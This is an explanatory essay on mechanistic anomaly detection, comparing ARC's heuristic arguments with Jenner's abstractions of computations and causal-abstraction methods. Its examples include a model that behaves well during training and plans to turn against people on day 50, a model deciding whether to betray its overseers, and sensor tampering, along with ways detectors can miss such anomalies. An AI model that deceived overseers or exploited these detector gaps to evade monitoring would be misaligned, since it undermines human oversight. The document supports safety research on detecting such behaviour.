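# Can abstractions of computations define a "mechanism" for mechanistic anomaly detection?

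## The detection problem and ARC's heuristic arguments

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed safety technique for AI models. It aims to detect when a model produces an output for different reasons than it did on a trusted dataset, a set of inputs on which people accept the model's behaviour as normal. Its users don't have to describe bad behaviour in advance, but they need an account of what happens inside the model when it behaves well. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, put the problem forward in 2022 and hoped to define "reasons" through heuristic arguments, which resemble mathematical proofs but yield estimates that later arguments can revise. In early 2023 the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner suggested that the definition might instead come from abstractions of computations, which are simplified descriptions of what a program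 or network does step by step. Neither proposal came with a finished definition of a "mechanism", which the technique needs in order to work.

### A diamond in a vault

The detection problem grew out of ARC's earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the task of getting a model to report what it internally represents about the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions look good only because they tamper with the cameras. The model may well represent the tampering internally, but the predicted images don't show it.

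Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) develops the standard example of a diamond in a vault. Several cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. On the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Someone then proposes a new action, and the model again predicts a diamond on camera. The predicted pixels are the same whether the action keeps a robber out or the robber takes the diamond and feeds the cameras a false image.

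Paul Christiano, who wrote the post, looks for the difference in the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the statistics of its inputs. The weights fix the model's behaviour by themselves, so an explanation in terms of the weights should exist without any reference to training, although one could also say that the model predicts a stable diamond because training rewarded accurate predictions. The explanation has to account for why millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, why different cameras show consistent views, and why the object stays the same from frame to frame. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up photons reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the image stays the same, but the arrangement of atoms has changed and the stability on camera now comes from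 the robber's skill at copying. Christiano argues that the explanation would fail even if the replica were exact to the atom. Atoms normally stay put because small disturbances are too weak to dislodge them, whereas the swap was a huge disturbance engineered to leave the arrangement as it was.

Let f map each input to a real number by running the model and measuring some property of its output, such as whether the predicted frames show a safe diamond. Over the trusted dataset D, f varies around its mean E[f]. For a new input x*, the problem is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new reasons.

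In an interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, illustrates ordinary anomaly detection with a factory that measures its widgets and rejects any that lie several standard deviations from the average. MAD would instead look for outliers in how the model processes an input, so it can pass a strange input that the model handles in the usual way and flag an ordinary-looking one that the model handles unusually.

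The same formulation covers a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons. Xu describes a model that checks every day whether day 50 has arrived and plans to turn against people when it does. If training stops at day 40, the check returns the same result throughout training, and any adequate explanation of the good behaviour must include that fact. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation no longer holds. An overseer could notice this without knowing what the model was about to do.

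### The test with a tolerance

A clean dataset does not guarantee a clean explanation. Even if D contains no case of tampering, tampering may have some small probability on the distribution that D came from, and the best explanation of the model's predictions would then include it alongside the honest mechanisms. Nobody has labelled which is which. ARC therefore proposed a test that considers many partial explanations at once:

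1. Find an explanation π of the model's behaviour on D.
2. Pick a tolerance ε larger than the probability of tampering, or of any other bad reason, on D.
3. Form sub-explanations by keeping some of the mechanisms in π and leaving out others. Call a sub-explanation "plausibly good" if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on D.
4. For the new input x*, look for the plausibly good sub-explanation that explains the least of the output. If it fails to explain the output, flag x*.

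ARC motivates the test with an idealised case in which a behaviour has N reasons that never overlap and occur with probabilities p₁ to p_N. A set of reasons is plausibly good if its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε) times the total. Because no labels show which reasons are actually good, the test errs on the side of false alarms and flags an output if any plausibly good set fails to explain it. If the bad reasons account for less than ε of the behaviour, the set of all good reasons is plausibly good and doesn't explain outputs that come from bad reasons alone, so the test flags them.

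We can run the test by hand on a two-input circuit. Paul Christiano (2022), in the comments under *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, offered "A(x) or B(x)" as the simplest case of one output with two distinct mechanisms. The numbers below are illustrative and not his. Let the output be d OR t, where d means the diamond is present and t means someone has tampered with the cameras. On D, d is true with probability 0.9 and t with probability 0.001, independently of each other. The output is 0 only if both are false, so it is 1 with probability 1 − (0.1 × 0.999) = 0.9001. Dropping a mechanism means setting it to false.

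| Mechanisms kept | Probability of output 1 | Share of the behaviour explained |
|---|---|---|
| d and t | 0.9001 | 100% |
| d only | 0.9 | 99.99% |
| t only | 0.001 | 0.11% |
| neither | 0 | 0% |

Under ARC's rule, ε must be above the probability of tampering. With ε = 0.002 (the verdicts are the same at 0.001), a sub-explanation has to keep 99.8% of the behaviour, and only "d and t" and "d only" do. On the input d = 0, t = 1, the circuit outputs 1 but "d only" gives 0, so the test flags the input. On d = 1, t = 0, both sub-explanations give 1, so the input passes. The input d = 1, t = 1 also passes, which is reasonable because the diamond is still in the vault.

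### What a definition of "explanation" must supply

All this is easy for the toy circuit because we can read its mechanisms from its formula, which we can't do with the arithmetic of a trained network. To run the test on a network, we need a definition of "explanation" that lets us drop parts of an explanation, decide whether it accounts for the behaviour on a single input, and feasibly find it. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* similarly divides the work into formalising explanation, finding explanations, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour is "because of" one.

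The parts of an explanation must be restricted, because if a sub-explanation could leave out individual inputs at will, the test would flag every input in the dataset. In a dataset of a million equally weighted cases, leaving out one case loses a millionth of the behaviour, far less than an ε of 0.002, so for any input there would be a plausibly good sub-explanation that fails on exactly that input. ARC saw this danger and wanted the choice of sub-explanations to resemble picking terms out of a sum, with no freedom to cherry-pick cases.

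Christiano gave a concrete meaning to dropping a part in his reply to a commenter, who worried about a model that computes, on every input, whether to tell the truth or betray its overseers. In training the result is always to tell the truth, so one can replace it with the constant "tell the truth" and still explain the training behaviour. On an input where the result is to lie, the constant no longer explains the output, and the test flags it. This works when the model computes the choice in one identifiable place. Xu, talking to Filan, doubted that real programs divide so neatly. He expected messy layers of interacting mechanisms, with no fact of the matter about how many there are.

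Single inputs raise a different difficulty, because explanations of behaviour on a dataset tend to involve averages and correlations, and a single input has neither. Xu's example has two sensors, a camera and a scale, each of which reports a diamond half of the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would report one a quarter of the time, but both do so half of the time because a real diamond sets off both. This correlation needs explaining, but on any one input each sensor only reads yes or no. ARC therefore asks about the conjunction, "camera AND scale". In training, random errors in both sensors at once were so rare that a plausibly good sub-explanation can leave that coincidence out. If someone then manipulates each sensor separately, the sub-explanation accounts for each reading but not for the conjunction, which reveals the manipulation.

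In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC named finding explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because it had some intuition for why formalising and checking them should be possible but no simple story for why finding them should be. Its later overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, still treats finding explanations and formalising them as separate lines of work. Christiano described both the search for an explanation and the search for a sub-explanation that fails on x* as problems in NP, which means that a solution can be checked quickly but may take impractically long to find.

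Christiano also asked whether there might be circuits with two clearly distinct mechanisms that no efficient procedure can tell apart. One of his test cases was an old primality check, which tests whether xⁿ leaves the same remainder as x on division by n. Every prime n passes, but so do certain rare composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, by what he called coincidence. An efficient procedure can tell these two cases apart, because a small change to the check stops Carmichael numbers from passing. In 2022 Christiano knew of no circuit with clearly distinct mechanisms for which such a procedure was impossible, but he had no formal account of why one should always exist.

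### The heuristic estimator

ARC's candidate for the definition came from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which starts by comparing heuristic estimators with proof verifiers. A proof verifier takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments, and always returns a best guess, using a default if there are no arguments.

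The default rests on the presumption of independence, under which one estimates the average of the product of X and Y as the product of their averages unless someone has found a connection between them. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. To estimate how many numbers x up to N make both x and x + 1 prime, one multiplies the two probabilities and gets N/ln² N, which grows without limit. Once someone notices that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, the estimate drops to a single pair, 2 and 3. Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that further arguments can overturn it. For twin primes, x and x + 2, the same method gives the same first estimate, and all the known corrections together raise it by only about 30%, but nobody has proved that there is no larger correction.

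Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up as averages do: the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- The estimator respects proofs. If someone can prove that X is never negative, there is a corresponding heuristic argument that keeps the estimate of X from going below zero, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
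- Arguments that have no bearing on X leave the estimate of X alone.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- Where the arguments give no reason to think X and Y related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal because nobody has defined "no bearing" or "no reason" precisely. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions, and they did not claim that meeting all six would make an estimator reasonable.

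A small circuit shows where the presumption of independence goes wrong and how an argument can correct it. The circuit takes three random input bits, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and ends in two AND gates that feed an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. If we treat every gate's inputs as independent, each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, and the estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 is (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, nearly one half. The true probability is 2/8. It is lower because the AND gates share an input, so they tend to output 1 together, and the XOR gate then outputs 0.

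One wiring that reproduces these figures has the shared input s = z₁ XOR z₃ and the AND gates (z₁ OR z₂) AND s and (z₂ OR z₃) AND s. Both AND gates are 1 for two of the eight possible inputs, a probability of 1/4, whereas independence would predict 9/64. A heuristic argument for this circuit would amount to the advice "track these two gates jointly". Using 1/4 as the joint probability, the estimate becomes 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4, which is exact.

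Cumulant propagation, the best general estimator that Christiano and colleagues could offer, turns such advice into an algorithm for circuits that add and multiply real numbers. The crudest version passes only averages from gate to gate. If z is a standard normal variable (average 0, variance 1), this version estimates the average of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, when it is 1. A better version also tracks covariances, which measure how much two quantities rise and fall together, and estimates the average of a product as the product of the averages plus the covariance. The full version adds joint cumulants, which extend covariance to three or more quantities. Tracking all of them would take far too much computation, so a heuristic argument here is a list of the cumulants to track, and the algorithm sets the rest to zero.

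Setting the uncomputed cumulants to zero can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9, and the covariance of X with Z has not been computed. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 plus twice the missing covariance. Setting that covariance to zero gives an estimate of −1.2, but the average of a square can't be negative. Of the six properties, cumulant propagation lacks only respect for proofs, but Christiano and colleagues judged that enough to make it inadequate. Rounding negative estimates up to zero would discard the information that went into them, and a simple version would also break the rule that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates. In this example, a better guess for the missing covariance, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, gives a sensible estimate of 0.42. For higher-order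 cumulants, Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair that avoided an exponential slowdown.

A list of tracked correlations is appealing for anomaly detection because one can shorten it. Xu told Filan that he thought of a heuristic argument as roughly a list of mechanisms and the ways they relate. Under the test, a new data point is anomalous if some heuristic argument explains 99.9% of the model's variance in training but does not explain that point. Cumulant propagation thus goes some way towards providing parts that one can drop. At the end of 2022, ARC was still working out how to judge single inputs in the special case of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model. This case was limited to models for which covariance propagation accurately predicts the variance on the training set.

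### Jenner's two suggestions

Jenner's *Research agenda* (2023) took a different approach. He wanted a general theory of how to describe part of the algorithm that a neural network or other computation uses while leaving out irrelevant detail, much as pseudocode describes a program. The main applications he had in mind were automated interpretability and MAD. He had been thinking about the agenda for about two months when he wrote the post, which contains no theorems or experiments.

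He wrote about MAD in a few sentences of a question-and-answer section, which open with "I haven't thought about this much yet", and in a slightly longer passage in an appendix on related work. One of the two ideas in these passages is that abstractions of computations could define what it means for mechanisms to explain an output. His example was the subcircuit, a small part of a network that researchers pick out because it accounts for a particular behaviour. A subcircuit is an abstraction because it discards the rest of the network, and it also looks like the kind of mechanism ARC was looking for.

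Jenner's other idea relies on the Curry–Howard isomorphism, a correspondence in logic between programs and proofs. It suggests that abstractions of programs may correspond to abstractions of proofs. An abstracted proof might then be a type of heuristic argument, one that is shorter than the full proof and no longer a proof itself, but that still gives a high-level account of why something is true. Jenner cautioned that such arguments were probably not quite the type ARC was studying and might not be defeasible. He wrote that abstractions offered a view of the problem that seemed about as reasonable as ARC's and that fewer people had explored, but he did not claim that it was better.

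Christiano wrote in ARC's post that causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method for testing hypotheses about what a network computes, might also serve as the definition of "explanation", though he expected it to run into similar difficulties. Jenner cited this remark in support of his own idea because he considered causal scrubbing an important example of what a theory of abstractions should capture.

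## An explanation as an abstraction of the computation

Jenner's idea needs a definition of "abstraction" that covers programs, circuits and neural networks, and *Research agenda* gives a provisional one. It treats a computation as a set M of memory states, a function, step, that turns each state into the next, and rules for loading the input, deciding when to stop and reading off the output. The memory state of a Turing machine is the content of its tape plus its internal state. For a circuit, the memory state lists the value of every node, with "undefined" for nodes that the computation hasn't reached, and each step fills in one more node.

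An abstraction is a map A from M to a set M′ of simpler states. Most such maps have nothing to do with how the computation works, so Jenner adds a consistency condition. There must be a function step′ on the simpler states such that

A(step(m)) = step′(A(m)) for every state m in M.

In words, running a step and then discarding detail gives the same result as discarding detail and then running the abstract step. Such an abstract step exists only if the abstract state determines the next abstract state. Suppose the states are whole numbers and each step adds 3. If A keeps only whether a number is odd or even, the abstract step switches between the two. If A keeps only the first digit, no abstract step exists, because 13 and 17 have the same first digit but the states that follow them, 16 and 20, don't.

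A subcircuit fits this scheme as a map that keeps the values of some nodes and discards the rest. When a retained node depends on a discarded one, the abstract step has to use a substitute, such as zero or the discarded node's value on some other input. The result is usually right only on some inputs. Another of Jenner's examples divides a circuit into modules, using a map that treats each group of nodes as a single node that performs the whole group's function. The grouping must not create loops, and the abstract state needs a counter that tracks when each group finishes. Jenner imagines a chess-playing network that one could describe as a search over moves, with one module that picks moves for simulated games and another that evaluates positions.

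### A detector that looks for failures of consistency

Jenner's agenda doesn't specify how to detect anomalies with an abstraction. A direct way, which he didn't propose, is to choose an abstraction that predicts the output on almost all of D, then flag a new input x* if the consistency condition fails while the model processes x*.

Suppose an abstraction of the toy circuit d OR t (diamond present or cameras tampered with) keeps d and the output, drops t, and has an abstract step that sets the output equal to d. With the earlier probabilities of 0.9 for d and 0.001 for t, the abstraction is wrong only when d = 0 and t = 1, which happens on D with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. On that input the circuit outputs 1 and the abstraction gives 0, so the detector flags it, as ARC's test did.

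If d and t are both 1, someone has tampered with the cameras, but the abstraction correctly predicts an output of 1, so the detector misses the tampering. ARC's test also passes this input. Intervening on d would reveal the tampering. If we set d to 0 and run the OR gate again, the circuit still outputs 1, but the abstraction predicts 0. On D, this stricter check fails whenever t = 1. This happens with probability 0.001, which is within the tolerance of 0.002 used before.

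Tampering that changes d itself is harder to detect. Suppose a network calculates d, an internal variable, from camera images, and a manipulated image sets d to 1 when the vault is empty. The output still equals d, and setting d to 0 by hand changes the output to 0, both as the abstraction predicts. To detect the tampering, we would need an abstraction that starts earlier and includes how the network normally calculates d from the images. The consistency condition doesn't specify how far back the abstraction should start.

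### Abstractions that never fail

The detector works only if the abstraction is imperfect. The consistency condition covers every state in M, including those that unfamiliar inputs produce. An abstraction that meets the condition exactly therefore can't fail on x*, and a detector that uses it will never flag anything.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, face a similar difficulty when they ask how part of a network could misrepresent its input. They imagine a network that compares two objects but processes one unequal pair as if the objects were the same. An algorithm that includes this exception describes the network perfectly, and under that description the network makes no error. The exception counts as an error only if we prefer the simpler algorithm without it, which fits the network slightly less well.

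Anomaly detection needs the same kind of preference, and consistency doesn't provide it. Jenner pointed out that keeping the full computation and collapsing it into a single abstract state both give perfectly consistent abstractions, though neither is useful. He therefore also required the abstraction to be minimal under some measure of size or complexity, and to help predict the aspects of the output that one cares about. He thought these requirements might be enough, but admitted that their vagueness hid much of the difficulty.

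They aren't enough under one natural measure of size, which counts one abstraction as smaller than another if its states can be worked out from the other's. The smallest consistent abstraction that predicts the output is the black box, which maps each memory state to the final output by running the rest of the computation. Its abstract step changes nothing, because the final output is the same at every stage. It is the smallest because the final output can be worked out from the states of any abstraction that predicts it. In the toy circuit, the black box maps d = 0, t = 1 to 1 both before and after the OR gate runs, so it stays consistent and the tampering goes unnoticed. Jenner reached this result soon after publishing the agenda and concluded that the map A should be simple to describe or compute. For a large network, this excludes the black box, because its map has to run the rest of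 the network.

A simple map can identify a mechanism. One of Jenner's examples is a tree of AND gates. His map combines all the values that later gates still need with AND. The result equals the final output at every stage, however the tree is arranged. If the circuit contains a NOT gate, the result changes partway through on some inputs and the consistency condition fails, which in this case does show that the circuit works differently.

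ARC's test also needs a set of sub-explanations. Coarser abstractions look like natural candidates, since forgetting t in the toy circuit is the same as dropping a mechanism, but if every coarser abstraction counts, the test flags every input. For any input x* in a large dataset, we can merge its starting state with that of another input that leads to a different output. The abstract computation can then be right about only one of the two. If it is wrong about x*, its error on D is no larger than the frequency of x*, which allows the cherry-picking that ARC wanted to rule out. Allowing only subcircuits would make cherry-picking much harder, because forgetting a node affects every input on which that node matters. Exact divisions into modules can't serve as sub-explanations, because they give the right output on every input.

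### The dispute over leaky abstractions

A commenter on Jenner's post objected to treating exact consistency as the standard case and everything else as an approximation to it. The commenter thought that "abstractions are almost as a rule leaky" and that any theory of abstraction should focus on the problems this causes. The commenter gave a safety result that holds only under exact consistency a 20% chance of being useful, and thought it would probably leave 90% of the work undone.

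Jenner agreed that nearly every abstraction people use to analyse networks would be leaky. He was less sure that leaks would be the main difficulty. Errors might accumulate and become unmanageable, but other problems, such as finding consistent abstractions efficiently, arise in the exact case too. He thought it reasonable to start with the exact case as long as the insights carried over to the leaky one, which he had already begun to look at.

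His defence is fair for a general theory of abstraction, but much weaker for anomaly detection, where an exact abstraction is no use. With a leaky abstraction, we have to decide which failures count as anomalies, a question that doesn't arise with an exact one. In the toy circuit, only tampering makes the abstraction fail. But most descriptions of a real network leave out details such as the exact weights, so they are slightly wrong on almost every input. The detector then needs a measure of error and a threshold, and an anomaly that causes only a small error will go undetected.

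Jenner expected that a leaky version of his framework would need a probability distribution over inputs and an abstract step that returns probabilities. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) develops a theory of this kind for causal models. Its example is total cholesterol, the sum of HDL, which lowers the rate of heart disease, and LDL, which raises it. The effect of changing the total is ambiguous because it depends on which type changes. Its "projected abstractions" still allow such a variable, and assign the lost information to the outside factors that the model leaves unexplained.

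### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Two methods from interpretability research give more definite criteria for when a simplified description explains a network. One is causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as a way to score hypotheses about what information each part of a model holds and how the parts combine to produce a behaviour. A researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph and matches its nodes to parts of the network. The algorithm then replaces some of the network's activations in ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. It takes the replacement from a random other input if the activation is irrelevant under the hypothesis, and otherwise from an input that gives the corresponding node of the graph the same value. The score depends on how much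 of the original behaviour remains.

To test the hypothesis "only d matters" on the toy circuit, we replace t with its value on another input from D. This changes the output on about 0.02% of inputs. To test "only t matters", we replace d instead, which changes the output on about 18% of inputs. But the average output is 0.9001 in both cases, because the replacement values have the same distribution as the originals. Both hypotheses would therefore look perfect if we compared only averages.

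*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) reports this weakness from tests on artificial graphs whose true structure was known. Causal scrubbing recognised correct hypotheses and could measure how wrong others were, but it also accepted some false hypotheses under which the model did better on some inputs and worse on others, leaving its average loss unchanged. Anomaly detection would therefore have to compare outputs on each input separately. When d = 0 and t = 1, replacing t with a typical value from D changes the output from 1 to 0, which exposes the tampering.

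The other method, causal abstraction, applies the consistency condition to interventions. A researcher changes a variable in the network and translates the resulting state into the terms of a simpler algorithm. The translated state must match the algorithm's state after the corresponding change. In practice, researchers usually set a variable to the value it takes on another input and measure how often the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. They call this proportion the interchange intervention accuracy.

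Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, compare these two methods with a third, locally consistent abstractions, which is the closest of the three to Jenner's original condition. It checks whether each node of the explanation follows correctly from the nodes that feed directly into it, and doesn't trace effects any further. Each of the three methods accepts some explanations that another rejects.

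| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Locally consistent abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the information in every node matters | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Includes an invented circuit that has no effect on the output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Names only one of two identical circuits whose results the network averages | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts |
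| Treats a value as fixed because it never varies on D | Sometimes rejects | Sometimes rejects | Can accept |

The last row matters most for anomaly detection. Christiano's solution for a model that might betray its overseers relied on replacing the model's decision with the constant "tell the truth". Methods that combine activations from several inputs can put the network into states that never occur on D. The decision may be different in those states, in which case the method rejects the constant. The strictest definition of a correct explanation could therefore rule out the sub-explanation that the detector needs. Jenner was unsure what it should mean for a mechanism to be important for the output if one wants to explain behaviour on D alone.

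The methods also differ in how they treat small errors. Jenner and colleagues imagine a network that simulates a double pendulum, a chaotic system, using 64-bit numbers, and an explanation that does the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Each step of the explanation is almost perfect, but the rounding errors grow, so its final output after a long run is completely wrong. A detector that checked only final outputs would raise false alarms here, even though the mechanism is the same.

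### How flexible the map may be

All these definitions depend on how we translate the network's states into the simpler description. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects are alike in both pairs or different in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. In earlier experiments, researchers had found no separate groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. The match appeared once researchers rotated the activation space of a hidden layer, so that each variable could be a direction across many neurons.

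More flexible maps can find abstractions that simpler maps miss, but with no limit on flexibility the definition becomes empty. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under fairly weak assumptions that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all information about the input and that some state of each layer can produce any given output. An arbitrarily complicated map can then recover the input from the activations, compute the output that the algorithm requires and return activations that produce it. The map can therefore carry out the computation it is supposed to describe, which makes this case much like the black box.

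The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, but the experiments also tested networks that had learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights. With linear maps, they came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model. As training went on, simpler maps became sufficient, so the complexity of the map needed seems to reflect what a network has learned. This fits Jenner's conclusion that the map must be simple, but Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance its complexity against its accuracy.

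Linear maps can also give false explanations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a network with one direction in its activations that separates inputs by some property and another, unrelated direction that changes the output. A linear map can combine the two into one variable that passes the tests of causal abstraction, even though the network doesn't use the property to produce the output. In one language model, they found a variable through which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

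They also studied two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where a benchmark had proposed "carry the one" as a variable the model plausibly uses. Rotations alone couldn't locate the variable, but a slightly more flexible map did. The unmodified model's accuracy was 99.1%. Accuracy was 98.8% after they removed the two-dimensional space the map had found, and averaged 99.12% after they removed random spaces of the same size. The model could therefore add almost as well without the supposed variable. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use it, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

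An anomaly detector built on such a variable would monitor something that accompanies the computation on D without taking part in it. Its alarms would also be hard to interpret. The theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it will work on unseen inputs. If a learned map fails on x*, the network may have used a new mechanism, or the map may have overfit D. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) notes that even a perfect match under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is located. Without that location, one can't tell whether tampering acted before or after the variable.

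Philosophers had already met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to run a program. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that almost any physical system counts as running almost any program if the mapping between them is loose enough. Geiger and colleagues respond by defining implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and they think the choice of class should depend on the purpose of the explanation. For anomaly detection, the permitted maps would have to be simple enough that a failure on x* is evidence about the network rather than the map, but Jenner's framework doesn't specify which maps are permitted.

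## Abstracted proofs as heuristic arguments

Jenner's second suggestion is that if abstracting a program also abstracts a proof, ARC's work on heuristic arguments might supply the standards that a theory of abstraction lacks, such as a measure of how much a simplified description explains.

### From programs to proofs

The Curry–Howard correspondence matches propositions with types (the kinds of data that programs take and return) and proofs with programs of those types. A proof of "A and B" consists of a proof of A and a proof of B, so it corresponds to a pair of values. A proof of "if A, then B" is a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B, so it corresponds to a function. For example, to prove "if A and B, then B and A", we write a program that takes a pair (a, b) and returns (b, a). A compiler that confirms the program's type has also checked the proof.

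In *Research agenda*, Jenner moves from abstracted programs to abstracted proofs, and then to heuristic arguments that are shorter than proofs but might not be defeasible.

The first step in this argument has a gap that Jenner doesn't discuss. A program proves the proposition that corresponds to its type. If a network takes an image and returns a number, the proposition is only that one can produce a number when given an image, and a program that ignores the image and returns 0 also proves it. Anomaly detection needs claims about the network, such as "on D, it predicts a diamond because there is one". A proof of that claim would be a separate program, and simplifying the network doesn't automatically simplify that proof. Jenner's examples of abstractions include type signatures, which keep only a program's input and output types and therefore, in logical terms, keep the theorem but none of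 its proof.

Richer types can express stronger claims, such as "returns the same list in sorted order", but a program of such a type has to include a proof of the claim, and training a network doesn't produce such a proof.

A possible repair, also not in Jenner's agenda, is to treat each run of the network as a proof. If the network f turns input x into output y, the record of the run is a proof that f(x) = y, with one line for each step. An abstraction that meets the consistency condition can shorten this proof. For example, we can show that 347 × 268 ends in 6 using only the last digits, since 7 × 8 = 56. But this is a complete proof of a weaker claim, not an approximate proof that the product is 92,996. The repair also covers only one input at a time, so a claim about all of D needs a run for every input, unless the abstraction lets many inputs share a run.

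### Plans and guarantees

Researchers in automated theorem proving have long used abstracted proofs that are not themselves proofs. Fausto Giunchiglia and Toby Walsh (1992) developed a general account of the practice in *A theory of abstraction*, which Jenner cites. They define an abstraction as a mapping from the statements of one formal system to those of another, usually simpler one. The mapping may keep every theorem of the original system and add new ones, so a proof in the simpler system may have no counterpart in the original.

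Suppose a key opens door 1 and a vault lies behind door 2. The key gives access to the vault if it opens the door that the vault lies behind. If the abstraction drops the door numbers, we can prove that the key gives access to the vault, but the proof fails when we put the numbers back. A theorem prover can still use abstract proofs as plans. It first finds a short abstract proof, then tries to fill in the detail, and looks for another plan if it can't.

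Such a plan fits most of Jenner's description, and it can fail when we learn more. But it doesn't give a probability that the details will work out, and if it fails, we get no new estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

Abstract interpretation, a program-checking method that Jenner listed as relevant but had not studied closely, gives guarantees instead. It runs a program on sets of possible values, such as ranges. If x lies between 0 and 1 and the program computes x − x, subtracting the ranges gives a result between −1 and 1. This range contains the true answer, 0, but is wide because the analysis doesn't track that both numbers are the same x. A better analysis can narrow the range, but no later argument can prove the original range wrong.

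Taking the midpoint of a guaranteed range turns it into an estimate, but Christiano and colleagues called an estimator that does this with proven bounds "extremely unreasonable". Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that we can prove nothing more about them. The estimator gives 1/2 for AB, although 1/4 is the sensible guess for two unrelated bits. It also gives 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four estimates add up to 2, but the true sum is 1 because exactly one of the products equals 1 and the others equal 0.

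Jenner's caveat therefore holds for exact abstractions on their own. Anything they establish is certain, but they provide no default guess about the rest.

### Treating discarded detail as independent

Jenner's idea has a stronger case if abstractions are leaky and the abstract step returns probabilities, as he expected a fuller version of his framework to require. Two full states that look the same in the abstraction can lead to different results, so the abstract step has to assign probabilities to several next states. When we apply this step repeatedly, we treat the discarded detail as if it were redrawn each time. This is a form of the presumption of independence, although Jenner doesn't make the connection.

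An example from Christiano and colleagues works this way. They place 15 balls at random on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction, and ask how likely it is that most of the balls will be on the left after 20 seconds. An exact state takes 60 numbers, two coordinates and two velocity components for each ball. Because the probability distribution over these states quickly becomes too messy to describe, Christiano and colleagues keep only the distribution for a single ball, which covers four numbers, and treat different balls as independent. A collision then becomes a random encounter with another ball drawn from the same distribution. By 20 seconds, each ball is almost equally likely to be on either half, so the estimate is about 50%. The calculation takes no longer for 10²⁰ gas molecules than for 15 balls.

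The estimate can also be revised. If all the balls start out moving almost straight up and down the table, in separate lanes, they never collide, and they stay on the left. The four-number description leaves this out because it gives every pair of balls a new chance to collide at each moment. Such starts are very unlikely, but their contribution to the leftward bias fades only as 1/t¹⁵ over time t, while the bias in the original estimate fades exponentially. After a long enough time, they therefore account for most of the remaining bias.

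Treating all gates as independent, which gave 30/64 for the circuit with two AND gates that share an input, is also an abstraction. It keeps each gate's probability but discards how the gates relate. A finer abstraction that also keeps the joint probability of the two AND gates corrects the estimate to 1/4. Moving to this finer abstraction serves as a new heuristic argument.

If we add the presumption of independence, an abstracted computation can give an estimate that new arguments can revise. The abstraction then plays the same role as the list of correlations in cumulant propagation, since it determines what to track. We need a separate rule for what we don't track, and ARC's best rule sometimes gives impossible results, such as a negative average for a squared quantity.

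Combining arguments is harder. Two exact abstractions combine easily, because we can keep both abstract states and update each by its own rule. For example, if we know whether a number is odd and what its remainder is when divided by 5, we know its last digit. With probabilistic abstractions, we know the probabilities for each but not how the two relate.

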